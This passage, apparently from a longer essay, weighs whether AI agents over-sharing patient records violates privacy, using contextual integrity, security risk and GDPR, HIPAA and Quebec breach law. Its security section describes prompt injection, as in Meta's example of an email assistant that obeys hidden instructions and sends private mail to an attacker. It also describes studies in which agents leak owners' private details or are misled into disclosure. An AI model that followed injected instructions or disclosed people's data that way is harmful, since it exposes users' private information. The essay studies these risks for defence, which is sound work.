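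Nissenbaum gave a different reply in 2019. She said that she had come to appreciate how many new practices have no reasonable precedent, and that an evaluator can judge them without one by mapping the flow and then directly considering interests, values and the purposes of the context. This lets the theory cover new practices, but it removes most of what made its verdicts predictable. Nissenbaum concedes that people argue about the purposes of a context more than about anything else in it. Two evaluators who agree that booking clerks shouldn't read diagnoses might disagree about whether letting a program process them conflicts with the aims of medicine.

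It is also unclear whether the verification agent is a recipient. If it is a tool, like a spreadsheet, then the clinic has the record both before and after the message, and no information has flowed to anyone. Nissenbaum defines a flow as the passage of information from one party to another, and her examples of roles (physician, priest, police officer, friend) are all human. In an earlier overview, however, Nissenbaum (2007) wrote of flows between individuals "and other entities". She was not thinking of language models in either text, so neither settles the question.

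The agents' roles are probably the best way to decide whether a message between them counts as a flow. Two agents that share the booking desk's work are hard to tell apart from one program with two parts, so a message between them is barely a flow. An agent that deals with insurers does a different job, under different norms, and may act on a diagnosis in ways that affect the patient, so it makes sense to treat a message to it as a flow even though the clinic runs both agents. The clinic's original message is a borderline case on this approach, because checking a booking is so close to making one.

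### Loose uses of the theory

Much AI research that cites contextual integrity does not apply it fully. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, reviewed nine projects that used the theory to evaluate language models. Seven specified all five parameters, but only one judged privacy by whether a flow was appropriate. The other eight measured things such as leaks of sensitive data or compliance with a statute. None of the nine mentioned Nissenbaum's procedure for deciding whether a norm is legitimate.

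Several of the projects turned the theory into data minimisation. One was AirGapAgent, where one model filters a user's data down to what the task needs before another model talks to outsiders. The newer *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a design for privacy-aware agents, requires an agent to consider Nissenbaum's parameters before it acts, but lists sending "more detail than the task requires" among the typical ways violations arise. The wrist referral would be a violation on that test, regardless of the custom among doctors.

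Shvartzshnaider and Duddu also object to where researchers get their norms. According to *Privacy Conductor* (2026), which applies the theory to document retrieval, early computer scientists in the field translated norms from legislation into formal logic, and later researchers have surveyed people about what they consider appropriate. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu regard both as stand-ins for the actual norms. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal but still violate their privacy. Surveys record preferences, and a majority might dislike disease reporting even though it serves public health.

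A benchmark from October 2026 shows that the criticism still applies. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 12 agents on 936 office tasks and reported leakage in 32.5 to 94.4 per cent of them, depending on the agent. To decide what counted as a leak, they checked each case against the text of a privacy policy. They also asked a language model to judge it as three characters with different attitudes to privacy, and kept only the items on which all three agreed. This is more careful than relying on a single judgment, but it still uses the same two stand-ins, policy texts and imagined preferences. Guo and colleagues also made sure that agents could complete every task without the protected data, so the benchmark contains no case like the drug advertisement, where the task needs the data and the flow is still wrong. Its leakage rates measure unnecessary disclosure of sensitive data to people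 who should not have it, which matters, but they can't show whether agents understand norms that go beyond necessity.

The opposite failure is to ignore context. In *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026) examined 31 papers on protecting what users type into language models. They found that more than three quarters of the papers proposed a method meant for every use, and that all 11 of the publicly available tools they found were also meant for every use. The study covers only users' prompts, but a filter that applies one list of forbidden words to every message between agents would have the same fault.

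Defenders of the looser approach say it is still useful. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) concedes that norms vary, change and are hard to encode completely, but argues that even partial adherence can make agents more trustworthy in practice. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu do not dismiss the earlier work, but they want researchers who measure minimisation or compliance to say so. That seems fair, because a reader who sees "contextual integrity violation" in a results table will assume that somebody checked the norms.

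### When agents copy each other

A theory based on norms also has to account for norms that change, and agents may change theirs quickly. In *Got a Secret?*, Priyanshu, Vijay and Pahwa (2026) simulated Moltbook, a site like Reddit where only AI agents post. They gave each of 2,533 agents a personality based on real Moltbook posts and an invented human owner with about 97 private details about subjects such as health, money and work. The agents ran on three OpenAI models and spent 25 simulated days reading, posting and replying in 124 communities. Another model then compared each of the 111,209 posts and replies with the profile of the owner of the agent that wrote it.

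Roughly 2,500 posts and replies disclosed something private. When a reply disclosed private details, the next reply in the thread also did so 12.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.6 per cent when it did not. This is the eightfold increase given in the paper's abstract, although the figure in the introduction is 5.1 times. Priyanshu and colleagues compare the effect to peer pressure.

Some of the increase may be due to the topic of the thread rather than imitation, since the comparison between replies does not separate the two. Disclosure rates ranged from under 2 per cent in communities about technical subjects to over 16 per cent in the one for introductions. A reply that discloses something is therefore more likely to be in an introductions thread, where the next agent would probably have talked about its owner anyway.

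In a second experiment, Priyanshu and colleagues placed one agent at a time in a frozen copy of the site, where they had planted popular posts by fictitious agents chatting about their owners. The number of planted posts ranged from none to one in every community. Across 7,000 runs with seven models, an instruction not to reveal private information helped some models much more than others. It cut the number of posts in which GPT-5 disclosed such information from 2,296 to 482, but GPT-4o's only fell from 2,624 to 2,102. Both models are now old. The main results compare models, instructions and lengths of run, and give little evidence of how much the planted posts contributed.

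The judging model received each post with the owner's profile, which showed who had sent the information, whom it was about and what type it was. It did not receive the rest of the thread, so it could not determine whether giving an owner's first name was normal in an introductions thread, which a judge must know under Nissenbaum's theory. Priyanshu and colleagues accept that their figures are an upper bound on real violations.

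If the effect is real, it seems to cause trouble for the theory. Suppose agents on such a site come to disclose their owners' illnesses routinely. If a norm is whatever members of a community usually do, these disclosures have become appropriate, and there are fewer violations as the agents behave worse.

Nissenbaum's theory can avoid this conclusion because its contexts are parts of human social life, and the owners took no part in forming the agents' habit and may not know about it. The habit departs from the norms under which people tell an assistant about their health, so someone would have to justify it by the interests and purposes at stake, and being common among agents does not justify it. A system that lets an agent work out the norms from its surroundings may still treat the habit as the norm, because the agent will learn from whatever the agents around it do. *Privacy Conductor*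 recommends that an accountable authority fix the norm in advance and that the system enforce it outside the model. In the clinic, the people responsible for patient records, not the scheduling agent, would decide what a booking clerk may see.

People's norms can also change. If most clinics adopt software that forwards whole records, patients may come to expect it, and that expectation could then count in the practice's favour. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* warns that the theory would favour data-hungry corporations if it were used as a legal standard. Companies that set the defaults for millions of agents are well placed to shape what people regard as normal. Nissenbaum acknowledges that practices may become entrenched because they suit the powerful. She hopes that an honest evaluation of interests, values and purposes will expose such cases, but someone has to carry it out, and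 none of the nine projects that Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed did.

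## The view that over-sharing matters for the risk it adds

On the security view, over-sharing is a problem mainly when it makes a later leak more likely or more severe. A security engineer looking at the clinic's message would want to know where the medical record is now and who could get hold of it, and wouldn't need to settle what patients expect of a booking clerk.

### Attack surface and least privilege

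The scheduling agent's message put copies of the patient's record outside the clinic's database, perhaps including one in a log. An intruder who can't get into the database may find it easier to get into the log. Every extra copy enlarges what engineers call the attack surface, meaning all the points at which someone could get into a system or take data out of it.

Leaks can also happen without an intruder. A developer might open the log to fix a fault, or a backup might keep a record the clinic thought it had deleted. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026), a study of how data spread through groups of agents, points out that sensitive data can reach the wrong agent even when nobody has compromised an agent or written a malicious instruction.

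Extra fields make a leak worse, though not more likely. Someone who steals a name and two preferred times has usually learned little, but the whole record would also give them the patient's diagnoses and social security number.

Trust between agents can make both problems harder to notice. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) considers a company in which one agent looks after employee records and another asks it for information. The task may need only a short answer, but the first agent adds names, salaries and home addresses. The paper argues that agents that share a goal and can exchange data easily apply weaker checks on what each may see. The mechanisms that make the agents efficient therefore enlarge what the paper calls "the most covert attack surface".

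The standard defence is least privilege, which gives each person or program only the access its work requires. A hotel does this by giving each guest a key to one room, so a thief who finds a lost key can't open the whole building. But according to Lahjouji and Colaco, agents tend to hold broader permissions than any single task requires, so anyone who takes over an agent can reach far more data than it was using. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what it is allowed to do there.

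Over-sharing can defeat least privilege even when every permission is correct. The clinic may have denied the verification agent access to the patient database, but that does not protect a record the scheduling agent sends it anyway. The verification agent then becomes a single point of compromise, because taking it over is enough to expose everything in the record.

### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how the number of copies and the number of fields together affect the risk. Suppose each copy of the data has probability p of leaking within a year, independently of the others. El Yagoubi and colleagues make a similar assumption that each agent can independently expose data. One copy stays safe with probability 1 − p, so n copies all stay safe with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Multiplying this chance by the number of fields in each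 copy gives the number of fields the clinic should expect to leak in a year.

In the table, p is 1 per cent, a figure chosen only for illustration. In this example, the booking needs three fields and the full record has 29.

| What the agents hold | Chance of a leak in a year | Expected leaked fields |
|---|---|---|
| Three fields, one copy | 1% | 0.03 |
| Three fields, five independent copies | 4.9% | 0.15 |
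| 29 fields, one copy | 1% | 0.29 |
| 29 fields, five independent copies | 4.9% | 1.42 |
| 29 fields, five copies that always leak together | 1% | 0.29 |

Sending the full record and letting it spread to five places increases the expected loss about 47-fold, from 0.03 fields to 1.42. The extra fields account for a factor of nearly ten and the extra copies for a factor of nearly five.

In the last row, the copies are no longer independent, and the number of separate ways to break in matters more than the number of copies. Suppose the only way to reach any of the five is to steal one administrator's password. The extra copies then add no risk, and the expected loss is 0.29 fields, about ten times the minimum. But if each copy has its own weak point, and an intruder who gets into one can open the rest, the chance of a leak is 4.9 per cent again.

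The factor of 47 also covers only the copies the agents made. The clinic's database holds all 29 fields whatever the agents do. If it too has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the patient's total expected loss rises roughly fivefold, from about 0.32 fields with a minimal message to about 1.70 with the over-shared one. The factor of 47 is the right figure for comparing two designs for the message, but the fivefold increase is a better guide to how much worse off the patient is.

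The calculation leaves out sensitivity and scale. It counts a preferred time and a psychiatric diagnosis as one field each, although a leak of the diagnosis could do far more damage. *Risk based approach*, a guidance page from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists sensitivity among the factors that determine risk, along with the scale and complexity of the processing. The calculation also covers only one patient, while a log may hold data on thousands.

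The result also depends on how long the clinic keeps the copy. A yearly probability suits a copy kept for a year. If the risk is the same at every moment, a copy that exists for one hour has only about a one in 870,000 chance of leaking. After a leak has begun, the clinic has to notice the intruder before it can warn its patients, and if it notices within minutes, it may be able to stop the copying.

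### The rule of two

The calculation also treats every copy as equally easy to steal, but some agents are much easier to attack than others. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a design rule meant to limit the damage from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, and the agent follows them. Meta describes prompt injection as an unsolved weakness of all language models, so its rule restricts what an agent can do once an attacker has taken control of it.

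Under the rule, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act without human approval or another reliable check. Meta gives the example of an email assistant that reads a spam message, follows the instructions hidden in it and sends the user's private mail to the attacker. The developer can prevent this attack at any step. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or wait for a person to check each draft before sending it to a new address.

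In a multi-agent system, over-sharing can break the rule without anyone changing an agent's permissions. Suppose the clinic's verification agent reads insurers' websites and sends them queries, but has no access to patient data. It has properties A and C, which the rule allows. When the scheduling agent sends it a medical record, the verification agent also gains B and should no longer work unsupervised.

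However, the rule doesn't measure over-sharing. A patient's name and preferred times are private data too, so even a minimal message would give the verification agent property B. Once the rule allows an agent to hold private data, it doesn't limit how much. Meta says the rule supplements least privilege and doesn't replace it, and the AEPD treats it as a minimum concerned only with cybersecurity. Meta also acknowledges that human approval has limits, because people may confirm a warning without thinking about it.

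### Risk in Articles 24 and 32

The security view also has support in the GDPR, on which the strict view relies. Article 24 requires a controller to take appropriate measures to comply with the regulation and to be able to show that it does. What counts as appropriate depends partly on "the risks of varying likelihood and severity" to people's rights and freedoms. Article 32 applies this approach to security, requiring "a level of security appropriate to the risk" that takes account of the cost and the state of the art. It lists encryption and regular testing among the possible measures. It also binds processors, the companies that handle data on a controller's behalf. Article 32 of the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) is nearly identical.

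Neither article requires perfect security. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (2023), a case about a cyberattack on Bulgaria's tax agency that affected more than six million people, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the two GDPR articles establish "a risk management system" and are not meant to eliminate breaches. A successful attack is therefore not enough to prove that the agency's security was inadequate. A court must first identify the risks of a breach and how likely and severe each one is, then decide whether the controller's measures were appropriate to those risks. The controller must prove that they were.

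This means the clinic has to work out what leaks the message made possible and show that measures such as encryption and quick deletion were adequate.

A French case shows how excessive internal access can count against an organisation under Article 32. In January 2026, France's data-protection authority fined France Travail, the national employment agency, €5 million. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Data breach* (2026), hackers had taken over the accounts of advisers who help disabled people find work. Those accounts gave access to data about people the advisers were not supporting, which "increased the volume of data accessible to hackers". The authority also criticised weak authentication and poor monitoring, so the fine was not for excessive access alone. These were human accounts, but the same reasoning would apply to an AI agent that holds records it doesn't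 need.

In 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Meta's Irish company €91 million over users' passwords that it had inadvertently stored unencrypted on its internal systems. As in the two hospital cases, the company was held liable without proof of a leak. SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission fines Meta Ireland €91 million* (2024) reports that the passwords were not available to outsiders, and that the inquiry examined whether Meta's security was appropriate to the risk. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ireland's DPC Hits Meta with €91 Million Penalty for GDPR Violation* reports Meta's statement that it had logged the passwords temporarily and had found no evidence of abuse. Medical records could end up in logs of agents' messages by the same kind of accident.

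### When low risk excuses over-sharing

Suppose the clinic encrypts the message and deletes every copy the agents made within an hour. Under the worked example's assumptions, five full copies that last an hour carry about 180 times less risk than a single three-field copy that the clinic keeps for a year. If the deletion works, a risk assessor could reasonably tell the clinic to leave the message as it is and spend its money on something else, such as clearing out old appointment letters.

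On the strict legal view, the message is still a minimisation violation, because confirming the booking did not require the diagnoses. The two views also disagree if the clinic sends only necessary fields but uses an insecure connection, because the message then adds risk without violating minimisation.

European regulators anticipated the argument that low risk excuses unnecessary processing. The Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, complained in its *Statement on the role of a risk-based approach in data protection* (2014) that people were wrongly presenting risk assessment as an alternative to established principles. It said that fundamental principles, including data minimisation, should stay the same "whatever the processing and the risks for the data subjects". The measures a controller takes to comply may vary with risk, so a small clinic with simple processing may need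 fewer assessments and less documentation than a hospital. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, which supports risk management, also accepts in *The Role of Risk Management in Data Protection* (2014) that risk management "does not alter rights or obligations", and presents it as a way to decide how to meet them.

Both documents are older than the GDPR, but its final text is consistent with their interpretation. Article 35 requires a controller to assess the impact of high-risk processing before it starts. The assessment must cover the necessity and proportionality of the processing and, separately, the risks to the people concerned. If low risk made processing necessary, there would be no need to assess both.

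The security view therefore doesn't give the clinic a legal defence for its message, but is more useful for deciding what to fix first. A clinic whose agents over-share in a hundred ways can't correct them all at once, and the strict view gives it little help in deciding whether to deal first with a diagnosis that is deleted within the hour or one that stays in a log for ten years. The Article 29 Working Party itself wanted regulators to focus enforcement on the areas of greatest risk.

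### Harm that has not happened

Critics of the security view can reply that risk is not yet harm. EU law makes this distinction when someone claims compensation. In January 2024 the Court of Justice considered a case in which an employee of a German electronics store had accidentally handed over a customer's contract documents. The National Law Review's *Compensation Under GDPR Only for Damage Actually Incurred* (2024) explains that the Court required the claimant to have suffered actual damage. The legal website activeMind.legal quotes the judgment as refusing compensation for "a purely hypothetical risk of misuse by an unauthorised third party", for instance when no third party has taken note of the data. A patient whose record passed only between two of the clinic's agents would probably receive no compensation.

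Compensation does not always require proof of misuse, though. According to the Court's press release on the Bulgarian case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-340/21* (2023), fear of possible misuse can itself be non-material damage. But the data in that case were already on the internet, so the fear followed a real breach.

These judgments limit who can claim damages, but they leave regulators free to act before harm occurs. People who hold the security view can accept that added risk is different from harm and still want to prevent the risk, just as a fire inspector has a blocked exit cleared without waiting for a fire.

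### Missing probabilities

A more practical problem is that nobody knows what p is. *SwarmLeak* (2026) tested whether attackers could get an agent to reveal protected fields from synthetic patient records. At least one field leaked in 0 to 99.4 per cent of runs, depending on which language model the agent used. These figures describe what happens when someone attacks, so an estimate of p, which is a yearly probability, would also have to include how often anyone tries.

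Existing security guidance gives organisations limited help. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security frameworks on how well they covered 193 threats to multi-agent systems. Data leakage had the second-lowest average of nine categories, at 1.34 on a three-point scale. The scores are a rough guide at best, because a language model generated the original list of threats. Lahjouji and Colaco point out that no benchmark yet tests an agent under one privacy policy across all the places where it handles data.

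Without good estimates, an organisation can choose a value of p that makes its over-sharing look harmless. If the clinic used 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the expected loss from the five full copies would fall from 1.42 fields to less than 0.015. The comparison between designs changes much less, since over-sharing is about 47 times as risky as a minimal message at the higher probability and 48 times at the lower one. An organisation that doesn't know p can therefore still use a risk calculation to argue that one design is safer than another, provided the copies are about equally exposed, but not to show that either design is safe enough.

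### Splitting data between agents

More agents do not always mean more risk. If each agent holds only part of a record, an intruder who takes over one of them gets only that part. This is a good argument for dividing work, but dividing it does not necessarily reduce the expected loss. Suppose the clinic divides the 29 fields among five agents with no overlap, and each agent has an independent 1 per cent chance of leaking its share. The expected loss is 0.29 fields, the same as if one agent held everything. The chance of some leak rises from 1 per cent to 4.9 per cent, while the chance of losing the whole record falls from 1 per cent to one in ten billion.

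That exchange is often worthwhile, because fields can be more harmful together than apart. A diagnosis without a name may not embarrass anyone, and a social security number is more useful to a fraudster who also has the name and date of birth. The calculation doesn't account for this because it only adds up the fields.

Splitting also lowers the expected loss if it keeps sensitive data away from the agents that are easiest to attack, as the rule of two recommends. If an agent that reads outside email has a 5 per cent chance of leaking and holds all 29 fields, the expected loss is 1.45 fields. If it holds only three and an isolated agent with a 1 per cent chance of leaking holds the other 26, the expected loss is 0.41 fields. These benefits depend on the agents not passing their data to one another. If five agents each receive the whole record, an attacker has more agents to target and can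 get the whole record from any of them.

Giving an agent less data can also add risk. *GapLeak* (2026) tested web-browsing agents that lacked information they needed for a task, using three agent frameworks and six models. Agents looked for the missing information in sources they had no authority to use, and misleading guidance on a website could then induce them to disclose what they had found. Instructions based on least privilege prevented only some of these disclosures, and agents given them completed fewer tasks.

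*GapLeak* distinguishes what an agent is authorised to use from what it can reach. Telling the clinic's verification agent to use only three fields leaves the other 26 at risk if the agent can still open the patient database. The clinic would also have to block that access and give the agent enough information to finish the booking without the database.

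## The view that only unauthorised access is a breach

On the narrowest view, only a confidentiality breach, meaning unauthorised or accidental disclosure or access, deserves alarm. Over-sharing that leads to no breach is a fault for engineers to fix as part of their ordinary work. Suppose the clinic deletes every copy of the scheduling agent's message within an hour, and no person reads the record in that time. On this view, the patient has lost nothing, because nobody new has learned her diagnoses.

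This view matches how people usually talk about secrets. Patients don't think a doctor has betrayed them when a secretary types the doctor's letter or a technician backs up the computer that stores it. Many people and machines handle records in any hospital. If every unnecessary movement of a record counted as a leak, hospitals would leak constantly, and the word would no longer be useful for distinguishing a badly written message from a theft.

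A practical argument for this view is that warnings are useful when the people warned can act on them. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022 on personal data breach notification under GDPR* (2023) give helping people protect themselves as a reason for telling them about a breach. A patient can watch for fraud if her social security number is stolen, but she can do almost nothing if one program sent another too many fields. After several letters about surplus fields, she may ignore one about a real theft. A security team could likewise start to ignore its alarms if every surplus field set one off.

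The argument also applies to research. AgentLeak's leakage rate includes over-sharing that no outsider sees, so a hospital comparing two products by that rate can't tell which is more likely to expose records to outsiders.

Someone could hold this view about the word "breach" alone and still accept that the clinic's message broke data-protection law. The stronger claim, that the message left the patient's privacy intact, depends on what privacy is.

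### Access and control

Kevin Macnish (2018), in *Government Surveillance and Why Defining Privacy Matters in a Post-Snowden World*, imagines leaving a diary in a coffee shop and returning to find it in a stranger's hands. He argues that if the stranger has not opened it, the owner has lost control of the diary but has not lost any privacy, because privacy is lost only when someone actually accesses the information. He applies the same reasoning to intelligence agencies that collect messages in bulk, arguing that storing messages nobody reads does not in itself reduce anyone's privacy, though it may be wrong for other reasons.

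On this account, a log containing the clinic's message is like the unopened diary. A defender still has to explain why the verification agent does not count as a reader. Richard Posner, then a US appeals court judge, supplied an argument in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis* (2005), a newspaper article defending the automated sifting of communications. He wrote that the sifting did not invade privacy because "a computer is not a sentient being", and that it kept most private data away from intelligence officers.

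The rival account defines privacy as control. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), Alan Westin described it as people's claim to determine for themselves "when, how, and to what extent" others receive information about them. In *Privacy* (1968), Charles Fried argued that it is "the control we have over information about ourselves", not simply the absence of that information from other people's minds. He gave the example of a man alone on a desert island, where nobody knows anything about him. It would be odd to say that the man has privacy, because he has nobody to admit or exclude.

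If privacy is control, the patient may have lost some when the scheduling agent sent her record, because that was not her decision. But a simple control account is too broad. Patients rarely choose which of a clinic's computers hold their records, so on this account they lose privacy whenever the clinic installs a new server. Ruth Gavison (1980) also objected, in *Privacy and the Limits of Law*, that a person who chooses to tell everyone everything has exercised control but has very little privacy left. Gavison defined privacy by how far others have information about a person, pay attention to her or can physically reach her.

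Leonhard Menges (2021) revised the control account in *A Defense of Privacy as Control* to deal with cases like the diary. On his version, people have privacy as long as any flow of their information to others comes from them in the right way. If the stranger never opens the diary, no information has flowed, and its owner still has privacy. This conclusion is close to Macnish's. In the clinic case, both accounts depend on whether a message to a program counts as a flow of information to anyone, which is also unclear under Nissenbaum's theory.

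The access account is harder to defend when software makes the decisions. Suppose the verification agent reads that the patient once had psychiatric treatment and, without being told to, offers her only appointments at times when a security guard is on duty. No person has learned of her psychiatric history, but it has changed how the clinic treats her. A defender can consistently call this unfair treatment and deny that it is a loss of privacy, but must then accept that a patient can have good reason to object to over-sharing even when nobody has accessed her data.

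It can also be hard to prove whether anyone had unauthorised access. In *I v. Finland*, the hospital's records could not show which colleagues had opened the nurse's file. If an organisation keeps no reliable record of access, a lack of evidence that anyone read a message does not show that nobody did. Anyone concerned only about actual access therefore needs good audit trails, which must not themselves contain the medical data they are meant to protect.

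### The GDPR's definition

Article 4(12) of the GDPR comes closest to the narrow view. It defines a personal data breach as a security failure that results in unauthorised access to or disclosure of personal data, or in their accidental or unlawful loss, alteration or destruction. The EDPB distinguishes breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A hospital locked out of its own records has suffered an availability breach even if nobody has read them. The clinic's case concerns only confidentiality.

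Under the definition, the message is a personal data breach only if a failure of security led to unauthorised disclosure or access. In the simplest version of the case, the clinic allows its two agents to exchange data freely and the software works as the clinic configured it. No security measure has failed, and no person has seen the record. The message is therefore probably not a personal data breach, even though it violates the minimisation principle.

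A lawyer for the patient could cite two passages in the EDPB guidelines. One says that unauthorised or unlawful processing may include "any other form of processing which violates the GDPR". Taken alone, this would make every minimisation violation a breach. That reading is hard to sustain, because "unauthorised or unlawful processing" is the wording of the security principle in Article 5(1)(f) and doesn't appear in Article 4(12). The next paragraph of the guidelines also says that a breach is a type of security incident.

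The other passage is a footnote, which says that security incidents need not involve an outside attacker and include internal processing that breaches security principles. If the clinic has barred the verification agent from medical records and the scheduling agent sends it information from them anyway, a security rule has failed and the clinic would find it harder to deny a breach. The outcome can therefore depend on which agents are authorised to see the data. The clinic could still argue that no person received anything, but neither Article 4(12) nor the footnote says whether access by software counts.

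Under Article 33, the controller must notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, unless the breach is unlikely to result in a risk to people's rights and freedoms. A processor must tell its controller. Under Article 34, the controller must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high, with exceptions such as when the data is encrypted so that an intruder can't read it. The controller must document every breach, including those it doesn't have to report.

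If an intruder read the patient's diagnoses in the clinic's log, the clinic would almost certainly have to notify the regulator and probably the patient too, but it might have to notify neither if the intruder took only an encrypted copy. The EDPB's *Personal data breaches what to do* (2025) gives a similar example of a burglar who steals a USB stick holding an encrypted archive. The organisation may not have to report the theft if the encryption is strong, the decryption key is safe and there is a backup.

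Another example in the same document shows that a breach doesn't require a hostile recipient. An insurance agent received a spreadsheet whose faulty settings let him see non-sensitive information about two dozen customers who were not his. He was bound by professional secrecy, reported the mistake at once and confirmed in writing that he had deleted the file. The EDPB concludes that the company need not notify anyone but must still document the event as a breach.

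The event was a breach because the insurance agent saw data he was not authorised to see, even though he was trustworthy and probably no customer suffered any harm. The narrow view is therefore more defensible if "unauthorised" includes people inside an organisation or working for it. A clinic receptionist who opens the agents' log out of curiosity and reads a diagnosis has caused a breach, just as an intruder would.

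The EDPB also notes that a breach is not necessarily an infringement of the GDPR. For example, a thief may defeat adequate security measures. Conversely, the clinic's message can infringe the GDPR without being a breach.

### HIPAA's presumption

American law takes a different approach. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 is the main federal law on medical privacy, and its rules bind health-care providers, insurers and the contractors that handle data for them. Section 164.502(b) of the federal regulations is similar to data minimisation. It requires an organisation to make reasonable efforts to limit health information to the "minimum necessary" for the purpose of a use, disclosure or request. Under section 164.514(d), the organisation may not use or disclose an entire medical record unless it can specifically justify needing all of it.

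This rule covers the clinic's message fairly directly. HIPAA counts sharing within an organisation as a "use", so the rule applies even though the record never left the clinic. The rule exempts disclosures to a health-care provider for treatment, and a provider's requests, because doctors often can't know in advance which part of a history will matter. That exemption is unlikely to cover a program confirming an appointment time. If nothing justified sending the whole record, the clinic has broken the minimum-necessary rule.

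It may also have to treat the message as a breach. eCFR's *§ 164.402 Definitions*, the current text of the regulation, defines a breach as the acquisition, access, use or disclosure of health information in a way the privacy rules do not permit, "which compromises the security or privacy" of the information. The minimum-necessary rule is one of those rules. The definition also expressly includes use, unlike Article 4(12) of the GDPR.

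The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, confirmed this reading when it revised the regulations in 2013. It said that uses and disclosures that violate the minimum-necessary rule may qualify as breaches, and that organisations must assess them like any other impermissible use. It also said that if the excess data stayed inside the organisation or went only to its contractor, that could help to show a low probability of compromise.

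That probability matters because the regulation puts the burden on the organisation. As *HIPAA Breach Definition and Four-Factor Risk Assessment (45 CFR 164.402)* explains, HIPAA presumes that an impermissible use or disclosure is a breach unless a documented risk assessment shows a low probability that it compromised the information. The assessment must consider at least these factors:

- **The data:** the message contained a full medical record with a social security number, which counts heavily against the clinic.
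- **The unauthorised recipient:** no person outside the clinic received the record, and perhaps no person at all.
- **Whether anyone acquired or viewed the data:** the clinic can answer this only if it knows who opened the message and its copies.
- **Mitigation:** quick deletion from messages, memory and logs would help.

The clinic would probably rebut the presumption if it had good access records and had deleted the copies. Without those records, it might struggle. Before 2013, an organisation had to notify people only if it found a significant risk of financial, reputational or other harm. HHS replaced that test because it thought organisations were setting the threshold for harm too high.

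HIPAA also excludes some internal mistakes from its definition of a breach. GPO's *§ 164.402 Definitions* (2020) makes an exception for a member of staff, or someone acting under the organisation's authority, who unintentionally acquires or uses health information. The person must have acted in good faith and within the scope of their authority, and no further impermissible use or disclosure may follow. A second exception covers inadvertent disclosure between two people at the same organisation who are both authorised to access health information. *HIPAA Regulations*, a commentary by the law firm Bricker Graydon, traces the exceptions to the statute, so Congress itself decided to exclude these mistakes.

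These exceptions fit two trusted agents in spirit, but their wording refers to people, so the clinic would have to argue that its agents acted under the authority of the staff who deployed them. Even then, "unintentional" and "inadvertent" fit a single error better than a setting that forwards every patient's record by default. A clinic that knows about such a setting and keeps it will find it hard to call the forwarding accidental.

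If the message is a breach, the clinic must notify the patient without unreasonable delay and within 60 days of discovering the breach. It must tell HHS within the same period if the breach affects 500 or more people, and can report smaller breaches once a year.

### Quebec's confidentiality incidents

Quebec's Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector has the broadest definition of the three. Law 25, which El Yagoubi and colleagues cite, added the relevant sections, effective September 2022. Section 3.6 defines a "confidentiality incident" as access to personal information, use of it or communication of it that the law does not authorise, or its loss, or any other breach of its protection. Unauthorised use therefore counts even without a security failure or a recipient.

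Whether the clinic's message counts as an incident depends on what the law authorises. Section 20 lets an organisation's employees and contractors see personal information without the person's consent only if they need it for their duties. If a human booking clerk received the whole record without needing it, the clerk's access would be unauthorised and therefore an incident. As in the United States, the wording does not obviously cover software. But because unauthorised use is separate from unauthorised access, a regulator could find that the clinic itself had misused the record, whether or not section 20 covers its agents.

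The clinic's best reply would be that it collected the record to provide care and used it for that purpose, and that the use was excessive but still authorised. The text does not rule this out. A Quebec clinic may also fall under a separate health information law, in force since July 2024.

Quebec limits the consequences of its broad definition. An organisation must record every incident in a register and take reasonable steps to reduce the risk of injury, but section 3.5 requires it to notify the privacy regulator and the people concerned only if there is a risk of serious injury. Section 3.7 lists what the organisation must consider when assessing that risk, including the sensitivity of the information, the likely consequences of its use and the likelihood that someone will use it to cause harm. If the message was deleted within the hour, the clinic would probably only have to record the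 incident in its register.

| Law | What counts | The clinic's message, unread | An intruder reads the same record |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | A security failure that leads to unauthorised disclosure or access, or to loss or alteration | Probably not a breach unless it got around an access rule | A breach, which the clinic must report to the regulator and probably to the patient |
| HIPAA | An impermissible use, access or disclosure that compromises the data | Presumed to be a breach until the clinic shows a low probability of compromise | A breach, with notice to the patient within 60 days |
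| Quebec's private-sector law | Unauthorised access, use or communication, or loss | Arguably an incident for the register | An incident, with notice if there is a risk of serious injury |

The definitions therefore support the narrow view less than the ordinary meaning of "breach" does. The notification rules support it more, because each law allows a clinic not to notify the patient about a harmless internal event, although HIPAA requires the clinic to prove that the event was harmless.

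### The EU's plan to report fewer breaches

EU institutions are considering whether to move notification further in this direction. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. According to LexBlog (2025), controllers would have to notify regulators only of breaches likely to result in a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. The same threshold would then apply to notifying regulators and the people affected.

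The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft of the member states' position, kept the higher threshold but stated that controllers would still have to document every breach and be able to demonstrate GDPR compliance. Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026) reports that member states' ambassadors agreed on a final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. This position includes the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026).

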